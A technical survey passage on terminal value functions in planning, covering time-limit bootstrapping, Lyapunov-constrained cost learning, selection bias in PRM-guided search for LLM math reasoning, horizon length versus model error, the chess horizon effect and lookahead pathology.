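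Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it walks and could walk forever. At γ = 0.99, the true value of walking is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Episodes last 200 steps, and the critic can't see the clock, so every step looks the same to it. In 199 cases out of 200 the target is 1 + 0.99V, and in the last case it is 1. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V

This gives V = 66.9, about a third too low. With episodes of 1,000 steps, V would be 91.

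The time limit distorts the values of some endpoints more than others, so it can change which plan looks best, whereas an equal error at every endpoint would be harmless. Suppose the robot can also dive for a prize of 80, which ends the task. The critic learns the prize's value correctly because diving really does end the task. A one-step planner then scores continuing to walk at 1 + 0.99 × 66.9 = 67.2 and chooses the dive, although continuing to walk is worth 100.

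The error can also vary with position. If the critic's input includes how far the robot has walked and every episode starts at the same line, the robot reaches distant positions only near the end of an episode. Their learned values fall towards 1, even though the robot could continue just as well from there. Halfway along, with 100 steps left, the learned value is 63.4. If the robot could earn 0.9 for a step of marching in place, the planner would score that at 0.9 + 0.99 × 63.4 = 63.7, compared with 63.4 for walking on, so the robot would stop making progress. With correct values, walking on scores 100 and marching in place 99.9.

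The remedy is to keep the term γV(s′) in the target when an episode ends only because of a time limit. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where episodes ended after three steps. The standard method learned to go to the nearer goal, while the corrected one learned to go to the more valuable goal. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of only 200 steps, and with the correction it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

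*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the same correction helped significantly, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit. A robot that falls after 50 steps never reaches the limit, so the error appears only as the robot gets better.

If the task really ends at a fixed time, the correct value at the end is zero, but the critic then needs to know how much time remains. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, a hopping robot with this information learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline to gain extra distance, which would be a serious fault in a robot meant to keep going.

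### Training the cost to fall along the way

So far, training has aimed to make the predictions as accurate as possible on average. That isn't quite what a planner needs, because a small error in the wrong place can stop it from moving.

Suppose a robot is three moves from its target, and each time step it spends away from the target costs 1, whether it moves or waits. The true cost-to-go is therefore the number of moves left to reach the target.

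| Distance from target | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Approximation A | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Approximation B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |

With A, a one-step planner at distance 2 calculates a cost of 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 for waiting and 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 for moving, so it waits forever, even though A is about twenty times better than B by the usual measure. With B, the planner always moves, because the terminal cost falls by at least the stage cost at every step. This condition defines a control Lyapunov function.

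Baltussen, Orrico and colleagues (2025), in *Value Function Approximation for Nonlinear MPC*, build the condition into training. They record the states, actions and costs of an expert planner with a long horizon, then fit a terminal cost to the recorded costs by least squares. They require the expert's action at every sampled state to lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost. The true cost-to-go meets this requirement, so the requirement would not reduce the accuracy of a network that could fit it perfectly, but it usually makes a network with a limited number of parameters less accurate.

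The test system was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, that has to stay at an unstable operating point. The expert planned 50 steps ahead, while the new planner used the learned cost and planned only one step ahead.

| Training states | Error without the requirement | Error with the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 683 | 0.313 | 0.351 |
| 1,403 | 0.537 | 0.605 |
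| 2,842 | 1.110 | 1.299 |

The ordinary fit was more accurate each time, but it made the reactor settle at the wrong operating point. With the requirement, the reactor reached the right operating point in all the plotted runs, and its performance was very close to the expert's. The one-step planner took about 15 milliseconds per decision, compared with 140 for the expert.

A finite sample of states can bound how often the requirement fails, though it can't show that the requirement holds everywhere. Using 2,842 random states, Baltussen and colleagues guarantee that it fails in at most 5% of the state space, with a probability of error below one in a billion. It failed in 4.8% of new test states. This guarantee is weaker than the formal verification that Mittal and colleagues assumed for their learned terminal cost, but much easier to obtain.

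The guarantee covers states drawn evenly from the whole space, but a controlled reactor spends most of its time near the operating point. Many of the failures were also there, because the true cost is almost flat near that point and small errors can reverse its slope. Baltussen and colleagues acknowledge that the system could still get stuck in a region where these failures occur, and they leave a proof of closed-loop stability to future work.

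## Why does search find the value function's mistakes?

A terminal value function can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong at the endpoint a planner chooses. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a score can be high because the endpoint is good or because the value function overestimates it. Comparing more endpoints gives the planner more chances to find one that the function greatly overestimates.

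### The winner's score is too high

Suppose ten endpoints are equally good, and the terminal value function scores each of them with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The highest of the ten scores still exceeds the true value by an average of 1.5 standard deviations of the error. With 100 endpoints the average excess is 2.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

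In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) approximate this excess as σ√(2 ln n) for n candidates, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. They credit Thrun and Schwartz with identifying the effect in 1993, in a form of reinforcement learning whose training targets include the highest of several estimated values.

Any error that all endpoints share still cancels when the search compares them, so only the part that differs between endpoints affects the choice. If three quarters of the error variance is common to every endpoint, the part that differs has half the standard deviation of the total error, and the excess for ten endpoints falls from 1.5 to about 0.8.

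When all the endpoints are equally good, the planner overestimates the value of its choice, but no other choice would have been better. When some endpoints are better than others, it can choose a worse one. In the next table, a good candidate is better than a bad one by two standard deviations of the error. The last column replaces the normally distributed error with the assumption that 1% of candidates contain a mistake that the scorer rates above everything else.

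| Candidates | Good one wins, if there is only one | A good one wins, if 10% are good | Pool contains a mistake that always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 32% | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A larger pool of candidates improves the choice if the share of good candidates stays the same and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, because the pool then contains more overrated good candidates as well as more overrated bad ones. It makes the choice worse when good candidates are scarce and the extra ones are nearly all bad, or when the scorer reliably overrates some uncommon kind of mistake.

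Dalal and colleagues analyse the case with a single good candidate that is better than the others by Δ. They put the largest useful pool at 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), which is about 8 in the example above. They describe this limit as conservative, and in the table the scorer still picks the good candidate from a pool of 100 in 32% of cases, compared with 1% for a random choice. As the pool grows past the limit, a bad winner becomes increasingly likely, but following the scores is still better than choosing at random.

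### Partly finished solutions as endpoints

The best measurements of this effect come from language models solving mathematics problems. Each action adds one step of reasoning, usually a short paragraph, and there is no reward until the final answer, which is either right or wrong. When a planner looks one step ahead, every stage reward is zero, so its choice depends entirely on how the process reward model (PRM) scores the partial solutions. In robot planning, simulated rewards would also contribute to the score.

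In *step-level beam search*, the language model writes K candidate steps, the PRM scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the best b. The model then writes K/b continuations of each, for K in total, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished. If the search discards every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, it can't recover them. With b = 1, this is receding-horizon planning with a horizon of one step.

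Many PRMs rate whether the latest step is correct, which is not quite the same as the value of the state. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, point out that a step can be correct without making progress, as when a model restates the problem or lists its constraints. An *outcome-supervised value model* (OVM) instead estimates the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from the current state, so it approximates the value of a policy.

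### Where search falls behind repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions and keeping them all. They tested the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Each method produced between 1 and 32 complete solutions per problem, and they measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

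With a single solution on GSM8K, search guided by a PRM beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search used more compute in these comparisons because it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

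The shortfall was larger on harder problems. At 32 solutions, OVM-guided search with DeepSeekMath trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, the gap on that level grew to 33 points.

To find out why OVM-guided searches failed, researchers completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written usable partial solutions at some step, but the search had dropped them all. In the rest, the model had written none. Generating more candidates while still keeping eight did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it, as one would expect if the extra candidates were mostly overrated ones that competed with the usable ones.

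Coverage makes repeated sampling look better than it is, however, because it leaves out the problem of picking the right answer at the end. It equals accuracy only where something else can check the answers, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared PRM-guided tree search with *best-of-N*, which samples N complete solutions and uses the PRM to pick one. It measured the accuracy of the final chosen answer on 23 sets of problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM.

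| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 72.7% | 82 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search keeping 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

The last two methods were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as much text. Going from 6 to 20 candidates per step more than tripled the text and did not help. The model could solve more problems than these methods got right, since at least one of the eight complete solutions was right for 79.8% of problems.

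The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N scores only complete solutions, where the PRM is most reliable, while beam search has to discard partial solutions when the scores predict the outcome least well. Monte Carlo tree search, which had the best average rank among the tree searches, also relies only on PRM scores for complete solutions, since it uses the language model to complete each partial solution before scoring it.

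Dalal and colleagues found clear gains from PRM-guided search, but they compared it with sampling one solution, with no selection. On 5,975 questions, beam search that kept four partial solutions raised three models' accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. When they replaced the PRM with the model's own confidence in its text, the same search left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Search with a usable PRM is therefore better than no selection, and Cinquin and colleagues' results suggest that selecting once, at the end, gives most of the benefit.

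These experiments used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading systems. Larger models may write good steps more often. According to the table of candidates above, that would make selection errors less harmful. A stronger PRM would also help.

### How bad partial solutions outrank good ones

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain these failures mathematically. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. They assume that a PRM's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and an independent, normally distributed error. The bound on the bias and the spread of the error may shrink as the solution gets longer, but never grow.

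Suppose the pool contains n₊ viable and n₋ non-viable partial solutions, and let Γ be the largest lead that any viable one has over any non-viable one before the random error. A search that keeps only the top candidate fails if every viable score stays below some cutoff and at least one non-viable score exceeds it. For any number λ, which sets the cutoff, the probability of failure is therefore at least

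Φ(λ/σ)^(n₊) × [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^(n₋) ]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a lucky error, and the second is the chance that some non-viable one gets a large enough error to win.

When one of sixteen candidates is viable and leads by two standard deviations, the best choice of λ gives a failure probability of at least 20%, and the exact probability is 41%. Keeping the top four candidates lowers it to 11%, because search then fails only if at least four non-viable candidates outrank the viable one. Joo and Klabjan prove a corresponding bound for beam search and conclude that a wider beam reduces the problem without removing it.

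In their analysis, the risk of error compounds with depth. If a search that keeps one candidate has at least a 5% chance of leaving a viable path at each step, its chance of still being on one is at most 60% after 10 steps and at most 21% after 30. The risk compounds even if later scores are more accurate than earlier ones, which they assume and Cinquin and colleagues measured.

The theorem gives a minimum failure rate for a given pool. It doesn't show that enlarging the pool makes failure more likely, and Joo and Klabjan note that more candidates also raise the chance of having a viable one. If errors are independent and the share of viable candidates stays constant, a larger pool does better, as in the third column of the earlier table. The decline that Yu and colleagues saw in some settings therefore probably involves errors that many similar partial solutions share.

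### Spreading the risk

Joo and Klabjan's remedy addresses these related errors. If several of the highest-scoring partial solutions use the same false argument, the PRM probably overrates all of them, and a beam made up of them is wasted. Their method, *maximin search*, assumes that similar partial solutions have similar errors, and keeps the group whose total value would be highest in the worst case. It maximises

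(sum of the scores) − c √(sum of the similarities)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the group, including each member paired with itself, and c limits how large the errors can be. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and Joo and Klabjan calculate it from the PRM's internal representation of the text.

Suppose the search can keep two partial solutions and c is 0.3. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.89, and a very different solution scores 0.80. The near-copies total 1.79, but their four similarities are all about 1, so the penalty is 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, which leaves 1.19. The first copy and the different solution total 1.70, with a penalty of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42, which leaves 1.28. Maximin search keeps this mixed pair, while ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies.

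Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small language models and a budget of 16 or 64 solutions, on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems and two years of the AIME, an American competition for high-school students. It was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. They report that it improved on ordinary PRM-guided beam search by 17% to 35% on average.

These are relative gains, and the listed accuracies give smaller averages, from about 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget. Most of the gain comes from the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. The largest absolute gain there was from 8.9% to 16.7%, or from fewer than three problems solved to five. On GSM8K and MATH, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.4 points. That is modest, but maximin search also beat best-of-N every time on these two sets, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and ordinary beam search did not do so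 consistently.

An experiment with deliberately corrupted scores supports the explanation more directly. When Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. They used only 100 problems, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but ordinary search also did much worse than maximin search at the highest noise level.

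Another way to rely less on the exact ranking is to choose at random, with better odds for higher scores. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the search kept a usable partial solution 2 to 12 percentage points more often, with the largest gains on difficulty levels missing from the training data. They measured only the selection of partial solutions, not final answers. Fadeeva and colleagues build a complete method on the same principle. The language model proposes a step, and the search accepts it with a probability that rises with two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the chance of reaching the right answer. After five rejections, the search draws one of the rejected steps, again favouring high scores. The method then chooses the answer by taking a vote across several independent solutions. Across five sets of problems, its average accuracy was higher than that of beam search,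 best-of-N style voting and the other methods they compared.

### When more computing provably helps

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that beam search can become more reliable with more samples. The search samples the next token N times from each partial solution, estimates each token's probability from how often it appears, and keeps the partial solutions with the highest estimated probability. It doesn't use a PRM for partial solutions, and a reward model scores only the finished answers.

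The selection effect appears here too, because a language model has a huge number of improbable next tokens, and any that are sampled by luck look more probable than they are. He and colleagues show that if the right token has a probability of 2%, ordinary beam search loses the best answer at least half the time on some problems, with up to 156 samples per partial solution. In general, if the right token has probability p, the number of samples beam search needs can grow with the square of 1/p. Discarding rarely sampled tokens before the ranking makes that number nearly proportional to 1/p.

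With this filter, the chance of losing the best answer falls exponentially as N grows. The proof requires the beginning of the best answer to be more probable than every rival beginning of the same length, by a fixed margin per token on average. Without this condition, a search that keeps one candidate fails at least three quarters of the time on one constructed problem, however many samples it takes.

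This doesn't contradict Joo and Klabjan. In He and colleagues' search, extra samples make each score more accurate, so overestimates shrink. A fixed PRM gives a partial solution the same score every time, so extra computing only adds more candidates that the PRM can score wrongly.

The same limit applies when the reward model chooses among finished answers. The bound on the loss includes a term 2ε√C, where ε is the reward model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability that the language model writes the best answer in a single attempt. If the best answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 50%, C is 1,024. A typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 then allows a loss of 0.64, and more sampling doesn't reduce that term. He and colleagues also construct problems where the actual loss is of this order.

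### Penalising endpoints where critics disagree

Robot planners also select from many candidates. If the 512 action sequences that TD-MPC2 compares had independent errors, the highest error would average about three standard deviations. The actual figure is probably smaller, because many of the sequences end in similar states with similar errors. But each further round of sampling near the best sequences may move the planner towards an overrated region. This selection effect adds to the critic's errors from the planner-policy mismatch.

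The disagreement penalty in PL-MPC, the method by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, is meant to keep the planner away from such regions. PL-MPC scores an endpoint as

average value − η × (standard deviation of the critics' values)

where η lies between 0 and 0.5 and rises when the disagreement is large compared with recent endpoints. Suppose the critics give one endpoint an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 12, and another 57 with a standard deviation of 2. If recent disagreement has averaged 7 with a spread of 5, η is 0.37 for the first endpoint and 0.13 for the second. Their scores become 55.6 and 56.7, so the planner prefers the second.

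The penalty can only counter errors on which the critics disagree. The critics are trained on the same recorded experience, so they may all overestimate an unfamiliar endpoint's value by about the same amount. Boyalakuntla and colleagues therefore describe disagreement as a rough indicator of uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of the error.

On balance-hard, a task where a simulated humanoid has to stay on an unstable board, PL-MPC raised the average score from 98 ± 18 to 387 ± 255. The ± values are standard deviations across training runs, and the second is large because the humanoid learned to balance in some runs but not others. On average, the humanoid stayed up for the full episode in 19% of attempts, and in the best run, 51%. On the hurdles task, the score rose from 199 ± 13 to 466 ± 200.

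PL-MPC had a lower average than its predecessor, TD-M(PC)², on five of the thirteen humanoid tasks.

| Task | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 922 ± 8 | 911 ± 7 |
| Crawling | 899 ± 64 | 855 ± 31 |
| Sitting, easier version | 932 ± 18 | 910 ± 39 |
| Sitting, harder version | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |
| Running | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |

The penalty is one of three changes in PL-MPC. The critic also learns from several observed rewards at a time instead of one, and the policy network imitates the planner's actions more closely when they come from successful episodes. Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, with three training runs per version. Without the penalty, the score fell from 387 to 206 ± 63 on balance-hard and from 466 to 296 ± 21 on hurdles. Removing the multi-step rewards instead lowered the balance-hard score to 186 ± 51 but raised the hurdles average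 to 530 ± 275.

Nobody has tested the penalty in TD-M(PC)² without the other two changes, so its separate effect is unknown. The ablations suggest that it helps in combination with them, though three runs are few for results that vary this much. The penalty may not have caused the lower scores on the other tasks. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues kept it but delayed the extra imitation until later in training, the score on the harder sitting task recovered from 635 to 805, and crawling rose to 971, above the predecessor's 899.

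## Does looking further ahead make the terminal value matter less?

Looking further ahead makes the terminal value matter less if the model is accurate, because correctly simulated rewards replace estimated ones. If the model is wrong, every extra step adds simulation error, which can eventually outweigh the benefit. A longer horizon can also leave the planner as dependent on the terminal value as before. Early chess programs, for example, used the extra moves to delay losses until after the search ended, where only the terminal value could account for them.

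### A bound with two errors

Sikchi and colleagues bound the loss from a wrong model and a wrong terminal value together. Their measure of model error, ε_m, is the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step. Over t steps, the misjudgement can grow to tε_m. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the predicted reward at step t can therefore be off by tε_m R_max. The model may also predict the wrong endpoint, which adds up to Hε_m V_max if terminal values lie between 0 and V_max. With discounting, these errors add up to

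C = ε_m [ R_max (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1)) + Hγ^H V_max ]

If the terminal value is off by at most ε, and the optimiser's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε_p, the total loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ^H) × [ C + γ^H ε + ε_p/2 ]

As with the bound for value errors alone, the denominator should be 1 − γ for a planner that replans after every action.

Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and terminal values lie between 0 and 2. Suppose also that the terminal value is off by at most 0.01, the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.0001, and the optimiser is perfect. A planner that replans after every action then has the following bounds.

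| Horizon | From model error | From value error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| 11 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| 50 | 0.175 | 0.001 | 0.176 |

The bound is lowest at a horizon of 11. There is a best horizon in the middle only because terminal values cover a small range here. If they could be as high as 10, the most that rewards of 1 per step can add up to, the bound would become

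2 / (1 − γ) × [ (1 − γ^H) D + γ^H ε ], where D = ε_m γ R_max / (1 − γ)²

This is a weighted average of D and ε. If D is smaller, the longest horizon is best, and if ε is smaller, a single step is best.

Even a small model error can raise ε_m to its maximum of 1, which makes the bound useless. This happens, for example, if a deterministic model places a robot one millimetre from where it actually ends up. Sikchi and colleagues use the bound mainly to argue that lookahead helps when value errors dominate, which they expect when data are scarce.

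### Scarce data can favour a short horizon

Scarce data also make the model worse. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that estimate their model from data and have no separately learned terminal value. They shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor γ, because rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away have little influence. That is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and two when γ is 0.5.

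They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to any of 5 states. For each problem, they created data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs with random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, calculated its best policy at eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how much each policy lost in the real problem at a discount factor of 0.99.

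The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, equivalent to looking two or three steps ahead instead of a hundred. The average was low partly because the researchers picked at random when several factors did equally well, instead of choosing the highest. The effects of an action also fade quickly in these problems, because each action can lead to half of the states. In a problem where a reward takes fifty steps to reach, a planner without a terminal value would need a longer horizon.

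Jiang and colleagues explain the result as overfitting. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and every policy that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be.

The proof that no candidate drops out as γ rises works by slowing the system down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. If the system is changed to stay where it is with probability 8/9 at each step, and otherwise move as before, the same policy is optimal at γ = 0.9. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates when γ is close enough to 1. As with endpoints, the planner has more chances to pick an overrated candidate when there are more of them.

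Their bound on the loss, which holds with 95% probability, combines the cost of ignoring later rewards with the cost of errors in the model:

(Γ − γ) R_max / [(1 − Γ)(1 − γ)] + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(40·S·A·P) / 2n )

Here Γ is the full discount factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. Raising γ reduces the loss from ignoring later rewards but increases the loss from model errors. More data reduce only the loss from model errors.

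The bound gets the direction right but doesn't tightly limit the size of the loss. At Γ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the term for ignoring later rewards is 90, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound also assumes that the planner has the true rewards. Jiang and colleagues remove this assumption in another bound, which replaces the number of policies with a measure of how well the policies' values can fit random noise.

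The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the search could sample only part of it. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a standard problem called RockSample. UCT did best at an intermediate depth whether it had 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

To choose a discount factor in practice, they divided the data into three parts, calculated policies from two and evaluated the policies on the third. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor for each amount of data, which no single fixed factor did. They warn that the evaluation can be biased when the data set is small.

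### How the structure of a problem shifts the best horizon

The 2016 bound by Jiang, Singh and Tewari covers only the cost of ignoring later rewards. Lefebvre and Durand extend this to the cost of model errors. They compare each discount factor with the *Blackwell discount factor*, Γ_B, above which the best policy no longer changes. A planner with an exact model gains nothing by looking further than that. Their bound is

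κ (Γ_B − γ) / (1 − Γ_B) × [ g(δ₁) + g(δ₂) ] + e (1 − γ) / (1 − Γ_B)

where g(δ) = (δ/2) / (1 − Γ_B(1 − δ/2)). As before, κ is the largest difference in value between two states. δ₁ measures how much the next-state probabilities change when a shorter horizon changes the policy, and δ₂ does the same for policy changes caused by model errors. The last part depends on e, the value lost through model errors when the planner uses the lower discount factor throughout.

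Lefebvre and Durand give recommender systems as an example of a problem where a short horizon may do little harm. If today's recommendation doesn't affect the results of later ones, the system can consider each recommendation separately.

Incomplete information can also favour a shorter horizon. Lefebvre and Durand took 10,000 random ten-state problems and made groups of states look identical to the planner. The fewer states the planner could tell apart, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. When all ten looked the same, considering only the immediate reward was optimal.

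They also trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to balance a pole on a cart. The highest discount factor, 0.98, worked best with perfect sensors, but a lower one could do better with slight sensor noise. With heavy noise, no factor worked. The algorithm had no model and did no lookahead, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about planning.

### When model errors do not accumulate

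A planner that steers a system to a target can tolerate some model error at any horizon. Suppose the planner assumes that the state of the doubling system doubles at each step without control, but the state really grows by a factor of 2.4. A three-step planner without a terminal cost still chooses u = −1.5x, so the real state shrinks to 0.9x. A planner with a very long horizon chooses u = −1.618x, and the state shrinks to 0.78x.

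The long plan's predictions are much less accurate at its end, but the planner measures the real state again before each action. With a longer horizon, the planner can even tolerate more error. The three-step planner stabilises the system for growth factors up to 2.5, and the long-horizon planner up to 2.618.

Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove a general result of this kind for planners with quadratic stage costs and no terminal cost. Their limit on the model error does not tighten as the horizon grows, whereas earlier limits generally did. Three assumptions account for most of the difference from Sikchi and colleagues' bound:

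- The model is exact at the target, and its error elsewhere is at most a fixed multiple of |x| + |u|, the size of the state plus the size of the action.
- In the model, some sequence of actions brings any state to the target at a total cost of at most B times the state's current cost.
- A small change in the state causes only a proportionally small change in the next state.

The proof compares the costs of the best plans from the predicted next state and the real one. The gap between the two paths can grow at every step, which is why earlier bounds got worse with the horizon. But the best plan also approaches the target, and all its steps after the first N₀ together cost at most B²(1 − 1/B)^(N₀−1) times the starting state's cost. Moldenhauer and colleagues therefore track the gap for only N₀ steps, use this limit for the cost of all later steps, and choose the N₀ that gives the best bound.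 Because the limit covers any number of later steps, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon.

In Sikchi and colleagues' setting, the model can be equally wrong in every state, and there may be no target where stage costs are zero. If the model is also wrong at the target, Moldenhauer and colleagues can guarantee only that the state ends up near the target.

They applied the result to a simulated inverted pendulum, using a standard numerical approximation of its motion as the model. The guarantee held for every horizon of 45 steps or more, while an earlier theorem covered only a small range of horizons. However, the model's relative error was only 1.5 in a million, and they accept that their bounds may still be fairly conservative. Discounting future costs by a factor of 0.95 per step increased the error the guarantee allowed, even though discounting alone reduced the stability margin by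 almost half.

### Postponing a loss in chess

Looking further ahead may not help if the planner can use the extra steps to postpone a loss. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a chess position where Black is about to lose a rook to a bishop but has enough pawns to win anyway. Many early programs pushed a pawn into the bishop's path instead of giving up the rook. The bishop took the pawn and attacked the rook again, so the program pushed another. After the program had lost four pawns this way, the game was a draw.

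These chess programs counted the pieces left at the end of each line of play. When a program was going to lose a rook, each pawn it gave up delayed that loss by two half-moves, one by each player, which was enough to push the loss beyond the end of the search. The program therefore counted only the lost pawn, although it was going to lose the rook as well. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named this the *horizon effect*.

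The usual remedy is *quiescence search*. Before evaluating an endpoint, the program checks whether a capture could greatly change the result, and if so, it follows the captures until the position is quiet. Without this, a program that looks one half-move ahead may take a protected rook with its queen, because it evaluates the position before the opponent recaptures. With quiescence search, the evaluation function only has to be accurate in quiet positions, and the program spends extra time only on lines where a capture could greatly change the result.

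Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives a position where following captures is not enough. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4, and White can't save the bishop. If it retreats to b3, another pawn advances to c4 and traps it.

A program that searches three half-moves first advances a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats to b3. The search stops there without finding the loss of the bishop, because the advance that traps it is not a capture. The program therefore gives up a pawn for nothing, and on its next move it gives up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

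Some programs searched two half-moves further along their preferred line before playing it. The extra search reveals the trapped bishop, but it can miss threats that take two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon did not adequately solve the problem and proposed applying the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search.

He also described the opposite mistake, where a program takes an advantage too early because its search doesn't reach far enough to show that a better one will still be available later. In one of his examples, a program advances a pawn immediately and wins a knight for it, which leaves a difficult endgame. Making two bishop moves first would have allowed the pawn to become a queen without letting Black give up the knight for it.

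Looking further ahead does work once the search extends past all the available delays. Friedel notes that modern programs solve the rook position in a second or two.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves, even though the search followed the rules of the game exactly. This effect, called *lookahead pathology*, can happen because the search combines many slightly unreliable evaluations.

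Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, positions are independent of each other, and the evaluation function misjudges a small share of them. Each position has two moves, and the player to move wins if at least one of them leaves the opponent in a lost position. If 61.8% of positions are won at one level, the same share is won at the level above.

When a player has two moves, misjudging the position after one of them changes the result one level up only if the other move leaves the opponent in a won position, which happens 61.8% of the time. Either position could be misjudged, so the share of errors grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.618 = 1.24 per level. With ten moves per position, the factor is about 2.

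In most real games, nearby positions have similar values. A good position usually has several good continuations, so misjudging one rarely matters. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is strongest when there are many moves per position, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function distinguishes only a few levels of quality. They found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

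Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT can have the same problem. UCT values each move by the average of the evaluations below it, and an exploration constant controls how much it searches moves it has tried less often. The researchers generated games 50 levels deep with a fixed *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. They ran UCT on 500 games per setting, with between 10 and 100,000 search steps.

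At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's decisions worse at every setting tested. At 0.9, the effect occurred mainly with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Standard minimax search, which assumes that both players choose the move with the best score, also made worse decisions as it searched deeper at critical rates of 0.7 or more.

Averaging can cause this even if every evaluation is correct. Suppose there are two moves per position and the critical rate is 1. The right move leads to a won position and the wrong one to a lost position. The table below gives the share of positions at each later level that are won for the searching player.

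| Levels further down | After the right move | After the wrong move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

The difference halves at every level, while the number of positions doubles. If the search covers ten full levels, the averages for the two moves differ by only about one percentage point.

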